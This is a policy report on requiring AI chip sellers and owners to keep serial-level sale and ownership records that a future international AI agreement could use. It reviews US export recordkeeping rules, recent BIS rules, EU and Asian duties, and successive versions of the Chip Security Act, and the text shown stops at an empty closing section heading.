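# Requiring Companies to Keep AI Chip Sale and Ownership Records for Future Verification

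## How AI chips are sold and why a later agreement would need old records

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed for video games. Nearly all powerful AI chips sit in servers in data centers. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk put the price of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. Developers of the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of these chips, and only a few factories in the world can make them.

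For these reasons, several researchers have suggested that governments which agree to limit AI development could check on one another by keeping track of the chips. No such agreement exists. If one were made, its inspectors would want to know how many AI chips there are, who owns them and where they are. Much of that information would be in the business records of companies that made, sold and installed the chips years earlier. The idea is therefore to require those companies to keep their records now, including each chip's serial number, so that inspectors can use them later.

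### From the factory to the data center

Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips but has other companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the designs onto silicon wafers, and packaging plants cut the wafers into individual chips and mount them. According to the Asterisk article, each chip carries a unique number from its manufacturer that is relatively hard to remove. TSMC and the packaging plants can know this number, but they deal with no customer except Nvidia.

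Nvidia usually delivers its AI chips as part of rack-scale systems, subsystems or modules, according to its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which comes with the company's annual report. Its Blackwell design combines 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one installation, so a single line on an invoice can represent 72 AI chips.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Some direct customers are large cloud companies and AI developers, so Nvidia knows which company will run those chips. But server builders, distributors and system integrators (firms that put together complete installations) are also direct customers, and they sell the chips on to others. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its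 data-center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This suggests that Nvidia sometimes has to work out who the final buyer was, although it may have better records than the ones it used for this estimate for investors.

The server builder mounts the modules in a machine and gives the machine its own serial number, usually on a label. At this step, the builder has both the chips' numbers and the server's number. If its staff record which chips went into which server, anyone who later finds the server's number on a shipping document can identify the chips inside. Otherwise, someone has to open the machine or switch it on to identify them.

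Distributors and resellers mostly handle servers in closed boxes, so they see the server's number but not the numbers of the chips inside. They also learn the name of the next buyer, who may be another reseller. The data-center operator can read the chips' numbers from the running machines and knows its own supplier, but it and the earlier sellers may not know of each other. The chain of custody is the unbroken sequence of holders from manufacture to destruction, and in an ordinary sale each company sees only the one or two links next to it. Each company keeps records according to its own habits and export-control law, which requires some sales records to be kept for a limited time.

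AI chips can pass through several companies and countries before they reach their final buyer. US prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 indictment that servers Supermicro assembled in the United States went to its facilities in Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia, and then in unmarked boxes to buyers in China. About $510 million worth of servers took this route within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to SOFX's account of the case. The defendants also allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers before inspections (Fortune, 2026), so a list of serial numbers still needs to be backed by physical checks of the hardware.

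### Why an agreement would start with a count

An agreement that paused large training runs, or capped their size, would need a way to verify that no party was secretly conducting a prohibited run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The parties locate the AI chips at one point in time, either through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor the chips so that they cannot be moved unnoticed. A party's initial statement of the chips it holds is called its baseline declaration.

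Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on a search for data centers to find the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which are likely to house AI chips, and from a distance the chips are hard to tell from other computers. A government that wanted to cheat could also put 5,000 H100s in each of twenty buildings, which would be much less conspicuous than 100,000 in one. Improvements in distributed training are making that arrangement more practical.

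A declaration proves little on its own. An inspector who draws a random sample from a list of declared chips can confirm that those chips are where the owner says they are, but no sample from that list will ever turn up a chip that the owner left off it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper that the later proposals cite, therefore set two requirements: the inspecting side must know which chips a party owns, and it must also know that the party has no secret stockpile. Meeting the second requirement takes a total from some source other than the party itself. Old sales records are a natural candidate, partly because sellers wrote them for their own purposes before there was any treaty to cheat on. (Export controls already give some buyers a reason to lie, so this advantage is not complete.)

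Analysts usually add up chips of different types in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. A chip with twice the rated speed of an H100 counts as two. To total a company's holdings, an analyst multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's rated speed relative to the H100, then adds the results. Rated speed may not match performance in practice, and an analyst cannot calculate the total from records that give a quantity but no model.

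Outsiders can currently only estimate how many AI chips each company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies some 20 million altogether. Five US companies own over 70 percent of the total, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute, derives these figures from analysts' research, company accounts, capital spending and its own study of large data centers, and it excludes smuggled chips from the Chinese total. For the TPU, the AI chip that Google designs for itself, the confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than Epoch AI's entire estimate for China. These estimates are precise enough for an investor, but not for an inspector looking for a hidden stockpile.

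Sale records alone could also miss Google's TPUs. Google designs these chips and installs them in its own data centers, so there may be no sale to record. Google is also the world's largest owner of AI computing capacity, and most of that capacity is TPUs. A record-keeping duty meant to support a later count therefore has to cover ownership as well as sales.

### Why chips become harder to trace

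Suppose governments reach an agreement in 2032 and its inspectors ask what happened to the chips sold in 2026. Some owners will have resold their chips, often to smaller firms that keep worse records. Others will have moved them to another site or country, so the recorded owner may still be right but the recorded location will be wrong. A distributor may have gone bankrupt, and its records may have passed to a liquidator or been lost. Many companies will have deleted their old records on a routine schedule, without intending to hide anything.

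These losses compound along a chain of holders. If each holder has a 90 percent chance of still having its record, an inspector has about a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of following a chip through five holders. At 80 percent per holder, the chance is about 33 percent. Real losses would be more clustered, since one failed distributor can take the records of thousands of chips with it. The intermediate records aren't needed if the present owner comes forward with the chip and its number matches the factory's list. They matter for chips that no one declares, because they identify the last known buyer, whom an inspector can ask about the chip.

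Chips are already hard to trace, even over short periods. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, described restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. But these cases involve people who deliberately hid where the chips went. For honest trades, the claim that tracing gets harder over time is an inference from how businesses treat old paperwork, and the 90 and 80 percent figures above are illustrative rather than measured.

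One reasonable objection is that old chips will not matter much by the time anyone signs a treaty. Shavit himself expected their importance to shrink as newer chips outperformed them. Sales are also growing fast, with Nvidia (2026) reporting data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 117 percent in a year. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, the chips that exist today would make up only an eighth of it in three years.

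That calculation weakens the case for reconstructing records of long-ago sales but strengthens the case for starting to keep records soon, since most of the chips that a 2032 agreement would have to count have not yet been sold. The old chips' eighth of the total would still be some 20 million H100-equivalents, less any that had broken down. Old chips can also become more useful to someone who wants to break the rules, even as their share of the total falls. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

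### Retention, reporting and registries

People who call for "tracking" AI chips can mean quite different policies, and the differences decide what an inspector could find out afterwards.

A retention duty is a legal duty to keep records for a set time, but not necessarily to send them to anyone. The files stay with the company, which limits the risk to trade secrets, but no one has an overview until someone with legal authority collects them.

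A reporting duty requires a company to send specified information to an authority. For example, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies with large computing clusters to report the location and computing power of each one (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later inspector could use such reports to learn where the large clusters were on a certain date, but without serial numbers the reports would not help much in tracing chips found elsewhere.

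A chip registry is a central database of chips and their current owners. Officials or companies update it when chips change hands. Car registration works similarly.

| Policy | What an inspector could learn years later | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retention duty | Which chips a particular company bought or sold, when, and from or to whom, if the files survive and the inspector can demand them | The total number of chips, unless every holder opens its files |
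| Reporting duty | What a company told the authority on a given date, even if the company has since closed | Anything the authority did not ask for, and changes between reports |
| Chip registry | The registered owner of each chip and the total for each owner, with past owners too if the keeper preserves old entries | Chips that nobody entered and transfers that nobody reported |

These policies are easy to confuse because they depend on each other. A registry works only if companies must report transfers to it, and an auditor who doubts an entry needs the original invoice, which someone must have kept. "Tracking" may also mean location verification, which is any method of checking where a chip physically is after sale. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 US bill, combined such checks with a duty to report signs of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

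If companies keep good serial-level records, which identify each chip or server by its own number, governments could later build a registry for a treaty and fill in its history. Without these records, a registry opened in 2032 would have to start with whatever owners chose to declare.

### Where the idea came from

Shavit's 2023 paper was the first detailed proposal of this group. It mainly describes a method for checking what chips have computed, and inspectors would use its "chip directory" to find the chips they need to examine. An international group of governments would monitor production at the advanced factories, which then numbered fewer than two dozen. Wafers and chips would pass from holder to holder under a secure chain of custody, and if any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its number to that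 owner, and the entry would change if the owner resold the chip or the chip was damaged. Individuals who bought a few chips could be exempt. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market and that governments might not be able to locate them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to examine how an AI treaty could be verified. An appendix describes a hypothetical treaty under which states would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip to an international organization, and keep that information up to date. Inspectors would then pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Baker uses the scheme to show that methods with a record of success in arms control could be adapted to chips, and says it is "not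 a policy suggestion".

In a February 2024 survey of ways to govern computing power, Sastry and colleagues described a version of the directory that they called an "international AI chip registry." They offered it as an idea to explore and disagreed among themselves about whether it would be desirable. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could search for signs of diversion. Reporting of computing use would be a separate measure. Sastry and colleagues were more cautious about the numbers on the chips than the writing in the Asterisk article, and considered it an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. The two accounts are compatible if existing numbers are good enough for owners who cooperate but not for those who tamper.

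Most later work takes a similar approach. Scher and Thiergart include a registry of chip owners and locations, which they think governments could set up in under a year, and they list tracking existing chips among the measures that need an early start. They noted that millions of relevant chips existed by late 2024 and that, to their knowledge, no one was tracking them centrally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their report again recommends tracking chips over data centers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) discusses enforcing US export controls and suggests that the same checks could one day serve an international agreement.

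Keeping records specifically for a future treaty is rarely the main proposal in this literature, and is usually either one part of a registry or an implied first step. Baker comes closest to arguing for it, and recommends building an incomplete verification system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, since international inspections began with research reactors and only later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

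## What companies must already keep

Companies that export AI chips from the United States must already keep records of those sales under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The main recordkeeping provisions date from 1996, long before the first controls on AI chips. Companies keep the files themselves and show them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on request. This suits an investigator who starts with one suspicious sale and traces others from it. Counting all the chips requires more information from the same files, and some of that information may never have been recorded.

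### Who must keep which documents

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* contains the EAR's recordkeeping rules. As of June 2026, they applied to exports of goods, software and technology from the United States, and to any later re-export, transfer within a foreign country, transshipment or diversion that the company knew about. A separate clause covers exports to Canada that involve a third country. Companies must also keep records of negotiations for these deals, but usually not of an inquiry that goes no further.

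The duty applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in such a transaction, whether as principal or agent, and it expressly includes freight forwarders. For example, when a US server builder ships a machine to Singapore, both the builder and its forwarder must keep their records. The duty also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who must keep records under another part of the EAR.

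Those papers include contracts, correspondence, memoranda, notes, invitations to bid, books of account and financial records. A catch-all clause adds any other records of a covered transaction that the company has "made or obtained". This is broad, but it preserves only what a company chose to write down. The builder must keep any packing list it made, including any serial numbers on it, but if the list reads only "40 servers", the general duty does not require the builder to record the numbers.

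Exporters of certain firearms must keep a record of each one's serial number, make, model and caliber. This duty falls on any party to the sale that creates or receives the information, and it applies to no other goods on the general list. BIS could extend this serial-number rule to AI chips with a fairly short amendment to the same regulation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts 36 kinds of document from the record-keeping duty. Most, such as freight forwarders' vessel logs and check request forms, are of little interest to an auditor, but sales summaries and warranty certificates could matter. Sales summaries would give an auditor a quick total to compare with individual invoices. Warranty certificates often link a specific machine to its owner, which is what an auditor would be trying to do. The rule is stricter for firearms here too, since exporters must keep the warranty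 certificates for certain guns if the address is outside the United States.

The rules also let a company replace its original records with digital copies if the system preserves the first image and logs every later change, including who made it and when. These safeguards would help an auditor who suspected that someone had rewritten old files. The system must also be able to find all of a transaction's records from a party's name, a country or a document's reference number. Serial numbers are not among the required search terms, so an auditor who found an undeclared chip and knew only its serial number might have to read through the files of every likely seller.

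### When the five years begin

Companies must keep these records for five years. The period starts from the export, any known re-export, transfer, transshipment or diversion of the item, or any other termination of the transaction, whichever is latest.

A company that exports a server in July 2026 and hears nothing more about it may delete the records five years later, in July 2031. If it learns that the buyer resold the server to another firm in June 2028, the five years start again, and it must keep the records until June 2033. If an agreement came into force in 2032, the company would still have the records in the second case but perhaps not in the first, which is one reason to doubt that five years is enough.

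Because of the word "known", a seller that keeps in touch with its customers may have to keep its files longer than one that loses sight of them. Yet an auditor would most need old files for the chips that nobody follows. BIS's guidance limits this problem a little because, as Avellar explains, exporters must make inquiries when a transaction shows warning signs and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. But the guidance is about spotting illegal diversion, and an ordinary resale between lawful buyers may raise no warning signs.

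### Inspection, and a possible preservation order

BIS can ask anyone in the United States to produce the records the EAR requires them to keep, and its officials may inspect and copy the records free of charge. If a company refuses, BIS's enforcement offices can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. People abroad who have to keep records under the EAR must also produce them on request, although the rule doesn't mention subpoenas for them.

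BIS may delegate these powers to other US officials, but Part 762 has no provision for foreign or international inspectors. Under an agreement, those inspectors would have to get the records through the US government unless a new law gave them access. BIS's own capacity is also limited. Avellar says the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and considers it unclear to what extent BIS systematically reviews the shipping and warehouse documents it has the authority to see.

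Another provision, § 762.6(b), has received less attention but could be valuable for a future agreement. If BIS or any other government agency makes a "formal or informal request" for a particular record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written authorization, even if the company has already kept it for longer than the required five years.

On its face, the US government could preserve a good part of the record of AI chip exports without a new law. BIS would ask the main exporters in writing for their AI chip sales records, and not release the companies from the ban on destroying requested records. It would have to send the letters before the five-year retention period ended, because after that a company may have lawfully deleted the files.

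This is an inference from the text, and it has several problems. The provision covers a request for "a certain record or records", so a company could argue that a letter about every AI chip it ever exported is too broad. Because the provision refers to requesting records, BIS may have to collect them, or at least be ready to, rather than just tell companies to keep them. A letter sent in 2027 might not cover sales made in 2028, so BIS would probably have to repeat it. A later administration could also release the companies with another letter. A permanent rule would be harder to undo, but the request would be much quicker and easy to send.

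A request for records cannot recover information that a company never recorded, and it would be a weak tool for checking sales that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover.

### Sales inside the United States and chips in stock

The largest group of such sales is probably domestic. Part 762 does not expressly mention sales from one US company to another for use in the United States. It does cover "any other transactions subject to the EAR", but the examples that follow this phrase concern services for foreign weapons programs, which have little in common with a US cloud company buying servers from a US builder. The more natural reading is that an ordinary domestic sale falls outside the duty unless the seller knows that the goods are going abroad.

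Relying on export records would leave a serious gap in an agreement on AI. US companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and much of it is in the United States. Sellers surely keep invoices for business, tax and accounting purposes, but the export rules don't assure an auditor of what those invoices contain or how long they are kept. Google's TPUs are even harder to track. Google creates an export record if it ships them to a data center abroad, but installing them in the United States may involve neither an export nor a sale.

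A second gap is in records of what a company has now, as opposed to what it once bought. As Avellar points out, the documents that § 762.2(a) requires companies to keep do not include inventory logs. The catch-all clause might cover a log that a warehouse made when an export shipment arrived, since that would be a record of the transaction. The clause is much harder to apply to a data center's running list of which chips are in which racks, because the EAR's general duty is about transactions rather than property.

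### Export filings and license applications

The government holds some information about past sales. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details in the online Automated Export System, which issues a number as proof of filing. The government still has its copy if the exporter goes bankrupt or deletes its own files. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all see the filings, according to Avellar, but the government keeps them confidential for commercial and national-security reasons.

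If an export needs a license, the application is another source of records. Exporters send applications and related documents to BIS through a system called SNAP-R, and Part 762 does not require them to keep copies of what they send this way. In some cases BIS may be the only party with a complete application five years later, so a plan to preserve old records has to include the agency's archive.

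License applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but Avellar warns that they capture cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. Suppose US exporters send 10,000 chips to a company in Thailand in 2025 and another 5,000 in 2026. The company then sells 4,000 of them to a Thai neighbor and scraps 500, which leaves it with 10,500. The filings still add up to 15,000. The resale produced no export filing because it was not an export from the United States, though there might be a license application if it needed a US license. Neither system would show the scrapped chips.

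Serial numbers are another problem. Avellar lists quantities and end users among the information BIS could use to check a facility, but the company would have to supply the inventory with serial numbers before the visit. An inspector could then confirm that the right number of chips was present, but would find it hard to tell whether they were the same chips the exporter had shipped.

Which sales license applications cover also depends on policy, which changes often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. If BIS approves such sales, its files will include lawful Chinese buyers, whom an agreement would certainly have to count. BIS can also attach conditions to a license, which could include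 a duty to keep an inventory by serial number. Sales to countries that need no license involve neither applications nor license conditions.

### Approved data centers

Companies in the Data Center Validated End User program have had a stricter duty. Under the program, BIS vets a data center in advance, and exporters can then send it AI chips without a separate license for each sale. In return, the data center must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to Avellar, who suggests that BIS could extend the same duty to other companies.

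Of the existing US duties, this one comes closest to what an auditor would want. The logs cover current stock, so they should reflect chips that have arrived, left or broken down since the sale. The half-yearly reports also create a series of dated statements outside the company's control. If a data center reported 20,000 chips in June and 17,000 in December, BIS could ask where the other 3,000 went while the staff who moved them still remembered. But the program applied only to data centers that sought BIS's approval, and those are not the most likely places for a hidden stockpile.

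The duty to keep inventory logs may no longer exist. BIS created the program in 2024 and changed it in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced and repealed in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, says in one place that the repeal removed the program's caps on computing power, and in another that it removed the program's whole framework from § 748.15 of the regulations. Since the program is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could have repealed only the rule's additions and left the original program in place. Anyone who plans to build on the duty would first need to check the amended § 748.15.

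### The rule of November 2026

The repeal was part of a larger Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in other countries, but it also gives exporters and data centers new reasons to identify their customers and record who they are. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order.

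Before the rule, a data center had little need to do so under export law. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, which it confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

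A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies.

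"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one. Two sites that each provide 500 H100s to the same Chinese company would therefore exceed the threshold only if they were linked in this way.

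To comply, an operator therefore has to know how much computing power it provides to companies from the listed countries across all its linked sites. Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in those countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. In a later audit, such records could help identify the company behind a shell company and show which buildings held large numbers of chips in a given year. But an operator could presumably work out its TPP from the model and quantity of its chips, without a list of serial numbers.

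The rule also applies to some chips that companies sold before it existed. According to Morrison Foerster, if a data center's use of its chips changes so that it passes the threshold, the company that holds the chips needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, a deadline Gayed calculates as February 17, 2027. BIS could learn from their applications about some large installations abroad, including chips that changed hands several times before arriving there. The applications would not cover data centers without such customers, or any that dropped them to avoid applying.

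Under a separate provision, AI chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the report, so the duty falls on the seller rather than the data center. The first monthly report under § 743.10 is due December 1, 2026, according to Gayed.

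Monthly reports could make these five countries the best-documented export destinations for US cloud companies' chips. Their usefulness years later will depend on what they contain, and BIS's summary of the rule refers only to "certain reporting requirements". Reports that list each server's serial number would let an auditor follow individual machines, while monthly totals would add little to existing export filings. Either kind of report would cover only what the seller delivered, so an auditor would need another record to show that a server later moved to another building.

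Companies that make and package advanced chips have their own duties under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January 2025. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise in one of the ways BIS allows. The November rule removes some of these options, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. Part 762 already required companies to keep the form that BIS uses to vet chip designers. These records concern the design company that orders the chips, so they can help establish how many chips a factory made and for whom, but not where the chips went afterwards.

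The November rule also amended Part 762. Some changes were to be expected because the June version referred to license exceptions that BIS has now abolished. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how to add up linked data centers, both of which could change.

### Duties outside the United States

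Many AI chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. The EAR still covers many of them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. The November rule leaves the worldwide scope of this provision in place. A foreign company may therefore have to keep records on such chips for BIS, but BIS's ability to obtain those records depends on its legal reach abroad.

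The European Union also requires exporters to keep records. Under Article 27 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, these records must identify the goods, their quantity, the names and addresses of the exporter and the recipient, and, if known, the end use and end user. Exporters must keep them for at least five years from the end of the calendar year of the export. This rule is more specific than the American list because it names the facts that the records must establish. However, it requires a description of the goods and their quantity, not their serial numbers. It also covers only goods that leave the EU, so a sale from a German distributor to a French data center would not normally count as an export.

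Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies need a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, and must give at least 30 days' notice. This reporting duty applies at a point where US officials often lose track of the chips. Singapore responded more cautiously to the November rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were consulting companies about the effect on business and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Taiwan's record-keeping law would matter most to an auditor who wanted production totals, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there. China's would matter most for chips that Chinese companies design and sell at home.

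The table sets out the main duties in the United States and the European Union.

| Duty | What the company must record or report | Level of detail | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| General US retention duty (EAR Part 762) | Contracts, correspondence, accounts and other records of exports and known later transfers | Whatever the company wrote down; serial numbers required only for certain firearms | Five years from the latest relevant event, or longer if an agency has asked for the record |
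| US export filing | Details of each shipment from the United States | Quantities and end users | Before each export; the exporter keeps its record for five years |
| US license application | The planned sale, for destinations and uses that need a license | Quantities and end users | Before the sale; BIS may hold the only copy |
| Data Center Validated End User duty | Inventory logs and reports to BIS | Present stock at each approved data center | Reports twice a year; may have ended in November 2026 |
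| Due diligence under the November 2026 rule | Customers' ownership and control, and computing power provided to companies from listed countries | By customer, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | Probably five years, under the general duty |
| Reports on sales to US-owned buyers in five countries | Exports, re-exports and transfers that use the license exemption | Not specified in BIS's summary | Monthly from December 2026, according to Gayed |
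| EU retention duty (Article 27) | Commercial and transport documents for exports from the EU | Description, quantity, exporter and recipient; end use and end user if known | At least five years from the end of the calendar year of export |

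## Bills and proposals that would add new duties

Several bills and proposals would fill some of the gaps that existing law leaves in AI chip records. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, is the closest to becoming law. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where exported AI chips are and who uses them. Think tanks and researchers have proposed more, including a full chip registry and a duty to report every change of owner.

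No bill in Congress appears to be designed to help verify a future agreement, and the Chip Security Act certainly is not. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), opens with aims that include protecting exported chips from diversion and theft, improving compliance with export law and detecting smuggling, so that the United States can ship more chips to more partners. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise presents the bill as a way to stop smuggling to foreign adversaries. An auditor could still use records that officials collected for this purpose, but Congress had no reason to consider what an auditor would need.

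### An optional record of each chip

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Its main provision would have given Commerce 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification for AI chips before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Companies with an export license or other authorization would also have had to alert BIS if they had credible information that a chip was not at the location in their application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

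Under the bill's enforcement provisions, the Commerce Secretary "may" verify the ownership and location of exported chips, maintain a record with "the location and current end-user of each such product", and require license holders to supply the information for it. All later versions keep this power.

This record would come close to a chip registry, but the Secretary could choose never to start one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could be very useful for verifying a treaty later, as well as for catching smugglers now. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but correctly reads the record as optional, since "may" gives the Secretary a choice. Few others have connected the bill to a future agreement.

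The word "current" could also leave the record without a history, because BIS could replace the old entry each time a chip changes hands. The bill does not prevent BIS from keeping old entries, but it does not require it to, and it sets no retention period. If Commerce put the new duties into the EAR, the companies' own papers would probably come under the general five-year rule.

The bill does not mention serial numbers, although BIS would probably need some way to tell chips apart to record the location of "each" one. The record also only has to name the end user, who may not be the owner. If a finance company owns 5,000 chips and leases them to a data center, the record could be complete without naming the finance company. An auditor who wanted to add up each owner's chips would also need the lease.

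The bill's drafters were unsure what record it required. In August 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsors the House bill, prepared a version for that year's defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) contains the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" and two possible answers: a record of each export, re-export or transfer, or a record of each license or application. A record of each transfer would be much more useful to an auditor because it would show every successive holder. The 2026 version omits the question and restores the original wording, which leaves the decision to Commerce.

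### How the bill changed

Huizenga offered another version in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would let Commerce request information from many more companies. The 2025 version covered only companies with an export license or other authorization. The new one covers anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of an AI chip bound for a foreign country. This would include server builders, who are often the only ones who can say which chips are in which server.

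Commerce could also argue that the June 2026 text lets it ask TSMC for information, which an auditor could compare with Nvidia's sales. The August 2025 draft exempted companies that make chips but do not design them from all its requirements, while the June 2026 text exempts them only from the requirements on security mechanisms. However, Commerce could ask only for what it needs for the record, and TSMC keeps most of its files in Taiwan.

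The power to demand information covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands in one, which leaves a gap for chips inside the United States. Under a separate clause, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. This does not bar BIS from adding domestic chips to its record if companies volunteer the information, but BIS could not use this power to make them do so.

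Other changes made the bill weaker. According to Rehman, the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 required companies to tell BIS whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the final rule only "may include" such a duty. The original Senate bill required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what chips are computing. An agreement that capped training runs would need such methods, but the bill no longer mentioned them by August 2025.

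The June text adds some research that could help an auditor. If Commerce finds that the security mechanisms need improvement, it would have to support work on tracing a product and its data "across the product lifecycle" where this would speed up the improvements. The research could eventually give the industry a common standard for recording a chip's chain of custody, but the text would not require anyone to use it.

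### What the security mechanisms would leave on file

Under the *Chip Security Act*, a "chip security mechanism" can be much simpler than a device inside the chip. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) added on-site audits, inventories and company certifications to the definition. The June 2026 text keeps these methods, along with location checks that use signals between the chip and a trusted server. The Commerce Department could choose different methods for different regions and companies, and its choice would largely determine what an auditor could find later.

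An inventory would be the most useful. If an inspector lists the serial numbers of 4,000 chips at a data center in Malaysia every year, the lists will show when each chip arrived and roughly when it left. Signals could produce an even more detailed history if somebody stores the results. A system that only raises an alarm when a check fails may keep no record of the chips that passed.

The third method is an attestation, in which a company declares that all its chips are accounted for. Companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that Commerce considers reliable can use it. The US companies must certify that they keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. To do this honestly, they would need a good inventory, but the bill does not say they must give it to BIS. A US cloud company with 40,000 chips abroad could satisfy the requirement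 with a short statement each year, while a local company with 4,000 might need a full inventory. The government could then have the least information about some of the largest groups of chips.

Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. A data center owner that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and an archive of such inspections would preserve the false counts. The bill would allow Commerce to make surprise visits but would not require it to.

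The June text excludes ordinary processors, network switches, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the security mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness. It would have to notify Congress at least 30 days in advance.

The schedule is also slow. If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late September 2027 to propose regulations and until the end of that year to issue a final rule. Companies could export most of their 2027 chips before the rule applied. Improved mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. Commerce could act before these deadlines.

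### Where the bill stands

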